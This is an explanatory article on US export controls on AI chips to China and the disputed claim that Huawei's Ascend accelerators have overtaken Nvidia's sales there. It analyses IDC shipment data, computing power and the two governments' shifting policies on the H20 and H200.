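# Huawei's reported lead over Nvidia in China and the US debate on chip export controls

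## The export controls and China's AI chip market before October 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. In late September 2026 Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, said that Huawei's AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, as the Russian-language ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). The lead is in doubt, because figures Reuters reported on 13 October still showed Nvidia ahead. People also disagree about whether such a lead would count for or against the US policy.

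### What the chips are, and who makes and buys them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. Developers use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. A large model can use thousands of accelerators at once. The speed of such a cluster depends on how fast the chips are, on the links between them and on the memory that supplies their data, and US rules have at various times limited all three.

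Companies that sell AI accelerators seldom manufacture them. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design their chips and pay a contract manufacturer, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to produce them. TSMC depends on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor comes from other suppliers. A June 2026 Associated Press report on the Chinese market, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), noted that no country has the whole supply chain at home. Because so much of the chain relies on American technology, Washington can apply export controls to factories well outside the United States.

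Huawei launched its Ascend family of accelerators in 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025). Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, and the research group Epoch AI treats its progress as a proxy for China's progress towards producing its own AI computing power. The market research firm IDC followed eleven Chinese suppliers in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) lists the next four after Huawei: Alibaba's T-Head, then Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, none with more than 7% of shipments. The buyers are mostly cloud and internet companies, including Alibaba itself, and developers of AI models such as DeepSeek.

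Nobody disputes that Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market before the export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell more chips in China, told the Associated Press that the company's share was about 95%. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share in 2025 at about 40%, with Huawei roughly level, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would fall to around 8% while Huawei rose to about 50%, ABC News reported. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to supply around 86% of a $67 billion market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The figures for 2026 and 2030 are forecasts that investment firms made before the autumn of 2026, not measured results.

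Chips were also scarce. Rui Ma, the founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that Chinese demand still exceeded supply, and Xu conceded in the remarks relayed by ServerNews that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even from its customers in China. In such a shortage, a supplier's sales depend at least as much on how many chips it can deliver as on which chips buyers prefer.

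### Chip controls and equipment controls

Under US export controls, a company that wants to ship a restricted item must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules. Some restrictions apply to an item whoever buys it, while others apply to buyers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for goods other customers can get without one. Each rule also states how BIS will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad using American software or technology.

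BIS said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that its rules of 7 October 2022 were meant to limit China's ability both to buy certain high-end chips and to make them. Chip controls limit buying by keeping finished accelerators above a set level of performance out of China, which reduces the computing power on which Chinese developers can train and run models. These controls take effect quickly, since within months data centers are missing the chips that Nvidia would have shipped.

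Equipment controls aim to stop China from making the advanced chips it can no longer buy abroad, though they work more slowly than controls on the chips themselves. They cover the machines, parts and software that a factory needs to produce such chips. The 2022 rules required a licence for items bound for any Chinese factory that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre class or finer (smaller numbers mean a more advanced process), with separate thresholds for two kinds of memory. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinational companies were reviewed case by case. The rules also restricted American citizens and companies from helping such factories without a licence, because chipmaking machines need constant service from their manufacturers.

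Export controls on chips cost Nvidia sales. Controls on chipmaking equipment cost the toolmakers money but do Nvidia no direct harm, and they help it by holding back its Chinese competitors.

### The rules from 2019 to 2026

The first US measures targeted Huawei itself. In May 2019, BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei on the list. Huawei could still design chips with American software and pay factories abroad to make them, so the Commerce Department restricted that too in May 2020, in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. In August, the department extended the restriction to foreign-made chips in general if US software or technology was used to develop or produce them. TSMC had to stop making Huawei's chips, and Huawei has since had to rely on Chinese production. Its difficulty making enough Ascend chips therefore began two years before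 the first rules on AI chips.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the controls were introduced. On 1 September 2022, it emerged that the US government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China, and the full policy followed on 7 October. Under the October rules, whether a chip was restricted depended on both its computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing the links in two new products, the A800 and H800, which could still do a great deal of computing.

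A year later BIS closed that route. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), published on 17 October, replaced the test of link speed with one of "performance density", which relates a chip's performance to its size. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, so that a Chinese firm could not buy through a foreign subsidiary. This was meant to prevent diversion, the movement of controlled chips to unlicensed buyers. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed weaker chips for its Chinese customers, including the H20, and Huang told investors that the company faced "a lot more competition in China now", the South China Morning Post reported.

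On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration imposed new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The HBM controls fall between those on finished chips and those on chipmaking equipment. HBM is a finished product, but the buyers here are chip designers, and a Chinese company with a good processor cannot complete an accelerator without it.

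The Trump administration first tightened the chip controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit the earlier rules, and sales stopped. Nvidia said its revenue forecast for the quarter to July would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions. By late August the government had granted licences to some Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reported from the company's earnings call that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under those licences, and that a deal to give the government 15% of the revenue was unfinished.

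On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. One condition was that the government would take 25%, according to the lawyer Dilyn Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. At the same time the United States raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

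The January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It draws the line with two numbers. A chip's "total processing performance", which is in outline its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, must stay below 21,000, and its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell generation is above the line and remains barred. For chips below it, the exporter must meet a list of conditions:

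- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for use there.
- The exports may not delay any American order, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from each shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, meaning the use of the chips over a network by someone who could not lawfully buy them.
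- The chips may not go to military users or uses.

Meeting all of these requirements does not entitle an applicant to a licence. American permission did not guarantee sales either, because by then Beijing was encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

### What the government said the controls were for

American officials have given several reasons for these rules, and their emphasis has changed over time. The best-known statement came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, three weeks before the October 2022 rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He was speaking about technology policy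 in general, but BIS quoted the phrase at its briefing on the new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), so it is fair to read keeping that lead as an aim of the controls.

American companies can widen their lead over China by moving faster, even if China's own chip output improves every year.

The stated reasons for the controls are mainly military. In its 2022 release, BIS said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told reporters in October 2023 that the controls protected technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications" (Axios, *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China*, 2023). The controls apply to civilian buyers, such as an internet company that wants chips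 for a chatbot, as well as to the Chinese army because, according to BIS, civilian technology reaches the armed forces under China's policy of "military-civil fusion".

Limiting computing power is the means to both of these ends, and at times an aim in itself. The 2022 rules restricted China's ability to build and maintain supercomputers. The January 2026 rule aimed for much less than the largest possible US lead. BIS wrote that the rule's conditions should ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

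In December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, BIS named two primary objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second made preventing Chinese self-sufficiency an explicit goal, which the equipment controls had suggested since 2022.

None of these statements includes protecting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as a goal. Raimondo's 2023 promise to minimise "any unintended impact on trade flows" was about limiting the controls' side effects. The law may partly explain the omission, since BIS issues these rules under powers it holds for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and a purely commercial aim would be awkward to justify under those powers. The Trump administration has come closer to stating a commercial aim. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary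 in charge of BIS, said in a January 2026 release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). A healthy American ecosystem presumably includes customers in China, though Kessler did not mention market share.

Keeping Nvidia's market share and preventing Chinese self-sufficiency are different goals, and a measure that serves one can damage the other. A ban on Nvidia's chips lowers the company's share by design. It also gives Huawei customers and revenue, which helps China become self-sufficient unless the equipment controls limit Huawei's production. Allowing the H200 helps Nvidia and may take orders from Huawei, but it adds to the computing power inside China, which the chip controls were supposed to limit. The fall in Nvidia's share from 95% can count as a loss if the policy is judged by the company's sales, but it doesn't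 measure what Chinese factories can produce. Assessing self-sufficiency requires knowing how many accelerators China can make without foreign machines and memory, while an estimate of computing power has to include every chip in the country, even smuggled ones.

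## What the October 2026 reports measured

Eric Xu made his claim in answer to a question when he and Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, met reporters at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. A transcript, 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), dates the event to 17 September, about two weeks before the remark became news in English.

One reporter asked about sales abroad, market share in China and the country's drive to make its own chips. On market share, Xu said that figures for Nvidia were hard to gather, but that Ascend was ahead in the data Huawei had collected. He gave no percentage or time period, and did not say whether he was comparing number of chips, revenue or computing power.

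Published versions of Xu's remark differ in how certain he sounds. In the transcript published by the business outlet Jiemian on 6 October, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (界面新闻, 2026), Xu says that Ascend "should" have passed Nvidia, using *yinggai*, a Chinese word that marks an inference. In the 芯智讯 text, he says it "has surpassed" Nvidia. That text is probably a translation back from English, because it leaves the word "infrastructure" in English within a Chinese sentence, and the "should" may have been lost in translation. According to ServerNews, the British technology site The Register reported the remark on 30 September as a claim about sales, although Xu had spoken only of market share.

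Later retellings added numbers. On 3 October 快科技's *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, put Huawei's share at 50% and Nvidia's at 8%, and credited "institutions" and data released at the conference. Xu does not give those numbers in either transcript. They match Bernstein's forecast for 2026, made months earlier, so someone appears to have mistaken a prediction for a result. On 10 October 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) pointed out that Huawei had disclosed neither a share nor a counting method. On 30 November 快科技's *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026) presented the claim of a Huawei lead as a recent statement and said it rested on Huawei's "full-scope" statistics, which is nearly the opposite of Xu's caveat.

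Xu was much more specific about supply. He said in the transcript from 界面新闻 that, with demand in China unmet, Huawei exported only small quantities of chips to a few countries that badly wanted them. Few Ascend 950PR chips, which Huawei sells mainly for inference, had reached the market. Systems built on the 950DT, the version for training, were still in testing, with volume deliveries due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 systems built on the older 910C, each with 384 chips, for a total of more than 384,000 chips. How many more Huawei could sell depended on how many its suppliers could make.

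### IDC's count for January to June

On 13 October, almost four weeks after Xu spoke, Reuters reported on an IDC study of accelerators shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. Reuters had seen the study, which IDC had not made public. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, is one of the fullest retellings. IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators in all. Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34%), down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000 (28%), up from more than 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin (part of Baidu) 4% and Hygon 3%.

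Those six shares add up to 81%. The other 19%, about 380,000 chips, must belong to AMD and smaller Chinese makers. Even without any of that remainder, the five named Chinese companies together had outsold Nvidia, with 47% of the market against its 34%, whichever single company came first. The trade publication Digitimes had made the same point in a headline on 24 July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

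The year-on-year changes allow a rough estimate of shipments in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000 accelerators, so it had shipped about 1.21 million a year earlier. IDC also divided the market by type of chip. It counted 991,000 GPUs, the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells and that grew out of graphics cards, down 26% on the year. It counted 1.016 million other accelerators, which have narrower designs and include Huawei's Ascend, up almost 80%. These figures imply a market of roughly 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025, of which Nvidia had nearly two thirds. The whole market therefore grew by only about 5%, and the main change was in who supplied it. Nvidia's lead over Huawei shrank from around 900,000 chips to 106,000.

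The figures are not fully consistent. According to IDC, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, but their published shares of the whole market add up to about 88% of that category, or between 85% and 91% allowing for rounding. At least one figure is therefore off by tens of thousands of chips. The error is probably too small to eliminate the gap of 106,000 chips, but the difference between 34% and 28% is best treated as approximate.

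IDC's figure of 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in six months is slightly ahead of the pace Huawei planned, but it is believable if IDC counted packaged chips and included the smaller Ascend models. ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei meant to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. A die is the piece of silicon inside the package, and a 910C contains two. The 910C plan would therefore use 1.2 million dies and leave up to 400,000 for other models, which makes at most a million finished chips in the year, or 500,000 every six months.

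### Which Nvidia chips did IDC count?

Nvidia's 678,000 is harder to explain because the company sells very little in China through official channels. 虎嗅网 quotes its quarterly report to American regulators, published in August 2026. According to the report, Washington had let Nvidia ship small amounts of the H200 to some Chinese customers since February, but Nvidia had not managed to sell everything it had permission for. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, these shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-center revenue. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no revenue from data-center computing in China.

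Licensed H200s can be only a small part of the 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's count, which works out to about 339,000 a quarter. One percent of $89.0 billion is $890 million, so if all of those chips had been licensed H200s, Nvidia would have received less than $2,700 for each, a small fraction of the price. The periods behind the two figures overlap only in part, but a shift of a few weeks could not explain so large a difference.

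The H20 does not obviously fill the gap either, since sales stopped in April 2025 and, Fortune reported, had not resumed by late August. Huang has even put Nvidia's share in China at zero, according to the headline of Mujtaba's article on the hardware site Wccftech, *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they include the B200 and B300. Nvidia had not answered a request for comment when 凤凰网科技's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) appeared on 13 October.

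IDC may count a chip when a server maker delivers the machine that contains it. H20s that Chinese companies stockpiled before April 2025 could then appear as shipments in 2026, although supplying hundreds of thousands of them a year later would take a very large stockpile. Nvidia also makes weaker cards that need no licence, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, which it designed for China with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. If IDC includes every Nvidia card in Chinese data centers, these could account for many of the units but little of the computing power. Some chips may also have been smuggled, and those would show up in a survey of Chinese servers but not in Nvidia's accounts as sales to China.

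IDC's count doesn't conflict with the filing, because Nvidia's "less than 1%" describes one product sold under one licensing arrangement, while IDC set out to count accelerators arriving in Chinese data centers from any source. But the list means that nobody outside IDC knows how powerful the average Nvidia chip in the count is, which matters a great deal for the comparison with Huawei.

### From units to computing power

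A unit share treats every chip as equal. To compare computing power, multiply each company's shipments by the power of its average chip. Huawei is ahead if

572,000 × (average Huawei chip) > 678,000 × (average Nvidia chip),

which means that its average chip must be more than 678/572, or 1.19 times, as powerful as Nvidia's.

Makers rate accelerators in floating-point operations per second. A petaflop (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaflop (EFLOPS) is a thousand petaflops. The rating depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each value, and a chip usually does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 950PR at 1 PFLOPS for 8-bit operations. This is consistent with the machine Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026, which linked 1,024 Ascend 950 chips for a total of 1 EFLOPS, according to 杨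 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the comparison here uses 16-bit ratings, taking the 950PR's as half its 8-bit rating. The remaining figures are the makers' published ratings, without the doubling that Nvidia advertises for a special case called sparsity.

| Chip | Computing power at 16 bits (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
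|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.148 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.989 | 4.8 |
| Huawei 910C | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Huawei 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |

On paper, an H200 has between six and seven times the computing power of an H20, so Nvidia's total depends on its mix of the two. If nine in ten of its chips were H20s and the rest H200s, the average would be 0.232 PFLOPS per chip, and 678,000 chips would total 157 EFLOPS. Huawei's total would be 286 EFLOPS if everything it shipped was the 950PR, or 458 EFLOPS if everything was the 910C, both well above Nvidia's. If nine in ten of Nvidia's chips were instead H200s and the rest H20s, its total would be 614 EFLOPS, more than Huawei's in either case.

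The next table gives Huawei's total as a multiple of Nvidia's, so that anything above 1 is a Huawei lead.

| Nvidia's mix | Measure | Huawei ships only 950PR | Huawei ships only 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% H20, 10% H200 | Computing power | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| 90% H20, 10% H200 | Memory bandwidth | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10% H20, 90% H200 | Computing power | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 10% H20, 90% H200 | Memory bandwidth | 0.29 | 0.57 |

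The two companies are level when about 33% of Nvidia's chips are H200s if Huawei's are counted as 950PRs, or about 63% if they are counted as 910Cs. The actual figure is probably closer to the 910C one, because the 950PR entered mass production only in March, as Mujtaba notes, and was still scarce when Xu spoke in September.

An H200-heavy mix looks unlikely from Nvidia's own accounts, since there were so few licensed H200s that it would require very large numbers of diverted ones. It would take far fewer Blackwell chips to change the total. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so if all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, replacing one in twenty with a B200 would raise the total by around 70%. If 13% of the 678,000 were B200s and the rest H20s, Huawei would have no lead left, assuming it shipped only the 950PR. Huawei was probably ahead on computing power in the first half of 2026 if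 most of Nvidia's chips were H20s or weaker cards, but IDC did not report whether they were.

The result reverses when the chips are compared on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. In the table, Huawei trails on bandwidth whatever the mix, and by a wide margin with the 950PR. Bandwidth matters because a language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each one. This reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with fast memory and modest computing power can still serve users well. The H20 is such a chip, because Nvidia cut its computing power and left the memory fast.

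That is partly by design. Forrester lists the 950PR for recommendation systems and "prefill", the stage at which a model reads the user's prompt. Arithmetic is the slow part of prefill, as it generally is in training. In Huawei's roadmap, the chip for writing the answer is the 950DT, which has memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second but was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

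The bandwidth result also assumes that Nvidia's chips were H20s and H200s. The RTX Pro 6000D and similar cards have less than half the bandwidth of an H20. If IDC's count includes enough of them to pull Nvidia's average below 2.7 terabytes per second, and Huawei shipped only the 910C, Huawei would lead on bandwidth too.

All these figures are peak ratings, which no customer reaches in practice. Epoch AI lists maturing "the software that determines how much of that hardware is actually used" among Huawei's tasks. Liao told the reporters in September that the software gap had narrowed greatly in 18 months, but he did not say how much of an Ascend chip's rated power a customer can now use. For training, the links between chips also matter. Xu conceded that the manufacturing processes available to Huawei limit each chip, but argued that the company makes up for it in how it connects them. He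 said Huawei's links carry up to 0.8 terabytes per second between racks, while Nvidia's current systems drop to 0.2. If he is right, a large Ascend cluster loses less of its rated power to waiting than a similar Nvidia cluster, a difference that adding up the ratings of individual chips doesn't capture.

### Whether both can be right

Xu and IDC could both be right. IDC's data stop at the end of June, and Xu was speaking in mid-September about a period he did not name. With Huawei's shipments rising and Nvidia's falling, Huawei could have moved ahead in July or August. To lead for the first nine months, it would have had to ship 106,000 more chips than Nvidia in the third quarter. A sudden jump is less likely, though, because Xu said that one of Huawei's two new chips was scarce and the other had not begun volume delivery, so the extra units would have had to come mostly from the 910C.

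He may instead have meant revenue, in which case Huawei leads if its average price is more than 1.19 times Nvidia's. The Financial Times estimated from orders that Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, as Mujtaba reports. Half of that, spread over IDC's 572,000 chips, is about $10,500 each. This fits a Reuters report of 10 September, relayed by 虎嗅网, that quotes for the 950PR had climbed from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (very roughly, from $8,500 to $11,500). At $10,500, Huawei would lead on revenue only if Nvidia's chips sold for less than about $8,900 on average. An H20 usually cost more than that and an H200 several times more, so this explanation holds for the first half of the year only if Nvidia's units were mostly cheap cards. It becomes more plausible later, because Reuters put early quotes for the 950DT above 250,000 yuan, and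 a company that counted its order book could soon report a large lead by value.

A simpler explanation is that Huawei and IDC counted different Nvidia chips. Xu said that Ascend was ahead on the data Huawei could collect. Nvidia's official sales are the easiest part of its China business to track, and by that measure Huawei was far ahead in 2026. Smuggled chips, old stock and cards bought through distributors are hard for a competitor to track, but a survey of data centers may well pick them up. This explanation fits Xu's complaint that Nvidia's share is hard to count, but it remains a guess because neither Huawei nor IDC has published its method.

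IDC's figures are the better evidence on units in the first half of 2026 because they cover a defined period, give a number for each company, and do not come from either competitor. For the months since June, the only evidence is Xu's claim. A statement that Huawei "leads" therefore needs to specify the measure and the starting date. On 29 June, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News already described Chinese companies such as Huawei as overtaking Nvidia in China, but IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead in units for the half-year then ending.

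### The forecasts for 2026

Several of the most quoted figures are full-year forecasts, and they do not all measure the same thing. In June, the research firm TrendForce predicted that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). It predicted 56% for Chinese chip companies and 23% for chips that internet companies design for themselves. IDC's figure for Nvidia alone in early 2026 is also 34%, but this is a coincidence, because TrendForce's 34% covers all foreign suppliers in 2025. Nvidia could still finish the year below 21% on IDC's count, but if the market is as large in the second half as in the first, Nvidia's second-half share would have to fall to about 8%.

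Bernstein's forecast of around 8% for Nvidia is much harder to reconcile with IDC's figures. The 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC has already counted would be 8% of a market of almost 8.5 million, so China would have to take in some 6.5 million accelerators in the second half of the year, none of them from Nvidia. Either the forecast is badly wrong or Bernstein counts something else, perhaps money or official sales. Bernstein's estimate for 2025 is also lower, at about 40%, while IDC's figures imply nearly two thirds for the first half of that year. Part of that difference may reflect a real fall in Nvidia's share during 2025, since H20 sales stopped that April.

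The Financial Times expected Huawei's AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60% in 2026, to $12 billion, which would put 2025 revenue at no more than $7.5 billion. The headline on Mujtaba's article misreported the growth rate as a 60% market share, an error similar to the one made with Bernstein's estimate. Morgan Stanley's 2026 figure for all Chinese suppliers, which Tom's Hardware also reported, was about $21 billion. Huawei's $12 billion would be about 57% of that.

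IDC expects China's accelerator shipments to rise by 19% over the whole of 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9%, 劉 writes. GPU shipments fell by 26% in the first half. If shipments in 2025 were split evenly between the two halves of the year, GPU shipments would have to grow by about 8% in the second half of 2026 to reach the forecast, and by more if 2025 was weighted towards its early months. Some of that growth may come from Chinese GPU makers such as Iluvatar CoreX, which Reuters reported had doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 this year. IDC evidently does not expect GPU shipments to keep falling at the pace of the spring, so its forecast does not support extending the first-half trend to put Huawei ahead by December.

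## Why Nvidia's sales in China fell

Nvidia can sell an accelerator in China only if Washington lets it export the chip, Beijing lets customers buy it, and those customers prefer it to the Chinese chips on offer. Summaries of the IDC figures tend to omit one of these conditions. TechNode attributed Nvidia's decline to US restrictions and the expansion of Chinese chipmakers. 劉 added that Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules permit. Export controls therefore only partly explain the period since July 2025, when Chinese officials began turning away chips that the US government was willing to license.

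US rules cut Nvidia's sales directly when they blocked a product, as they did with the H20 in April 2025. They also cut sales indirectly, because Nvidia could legally offer Chinese companies only a weakened chip to compete with Huawei's best. Blackwell chips stayed off limits throughout, but the US and Chinese governments both changed their positions on the H20 and H200 several times.

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
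|---|---|---|
| April to mid-July 2025 | Stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence | Companies stepped up tests of Chinese chips |
| Mid-July to early December 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again | Discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 to early July 2026 | Opened the way for H200 sales to approved customers | Held back purchases |
| From July 2026 | Licensed more H200 buyers | Allowed limited purchases, case by case |

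### Beijing's campaign against the H20

In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration said that Nvidia could sell the H20 again. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only America's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to a Financial Times report relayed by OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, three agencies then pushed harder for companies to use Chinese chips: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the industry ministry.

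Chinese officials publicly cited security concerns. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain "backdoors", hidden functions that would let a manufacturer control a device or collect its data, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risks of its H20 chip. The official account, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said the purpose was to protect Chinese users' networks and data. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors.

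Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes a translation of the CAC's notice. The notice cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely was mature. It did not mention any test of an H20.

The Chips Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add location verification to restricted chips so that officials could find smuggled ones. The administration's AI Action Plan, released a week before the summons, also backed exploring the idea. Neither had the force of law, and a chip that reports its location does not necessarily have a remote off switch. Still, the proposals gave Chinese regulators an argument against a chip that US export controls allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

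A summons carries no penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The danger for Nvidia was that a formal review could follow. In 2023 the CAC reviewed products from the American memory maker Micron for seven weeks and failed them. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to drop Micron, and many other Chinese companies became wary of it.

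Officials also gave companies instructions in private. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that over the previous few weeks authorities had sent a range of firms notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Fudzilla, relaying a Financial Times report, said the CAC had gone further and told large platforms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to freeze their H20 purchases. The CAC used "window guidance", an informal instruction that regulators do not publish, so outsiders cannot tell how far the freeze extended.

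Lutnick's remarks probably sped up a change that was already under way. A person close to the regulators said the remarks gave officials "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips. Fudzilla traced the rethink to companies' increased testing of Huawei and Cambricon chips during the American ban that spring.

It is unknown how many H20 sales Nvidia lost because of this. The US government was also holding up those sales, because the terms of its 15% cut were still unsettled in late August, and no published figure separates its effect from the Chinese government's.

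### Import approvals for the H200

Beijing's role in the fall is easier to see with the H200, because Washington had approved the chip by early 2026. Chinese officials "deliberately restricted" purchases of it, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the company had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and that it was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Meanwhile, the US was licensing sales to a wider group of buyers, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

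The US conditions on each shipment, such as laboratory checks and a cap on volume, may also have slowed deliveries. But Kress was talking about China's permission to import, and deliveries picked up only after Beijing changed its position.

That change became public on 8 July, when the technology news site The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng adds that they had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The total might stay below 200,000 H200s, while a single data center could use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips.

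By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but that most of those had to stay outside mainland China. Chips that a Chinese company runs abroad add to its computing power and to Nvidia's revenue, but they are not included in counts of shipments to data centers in China.

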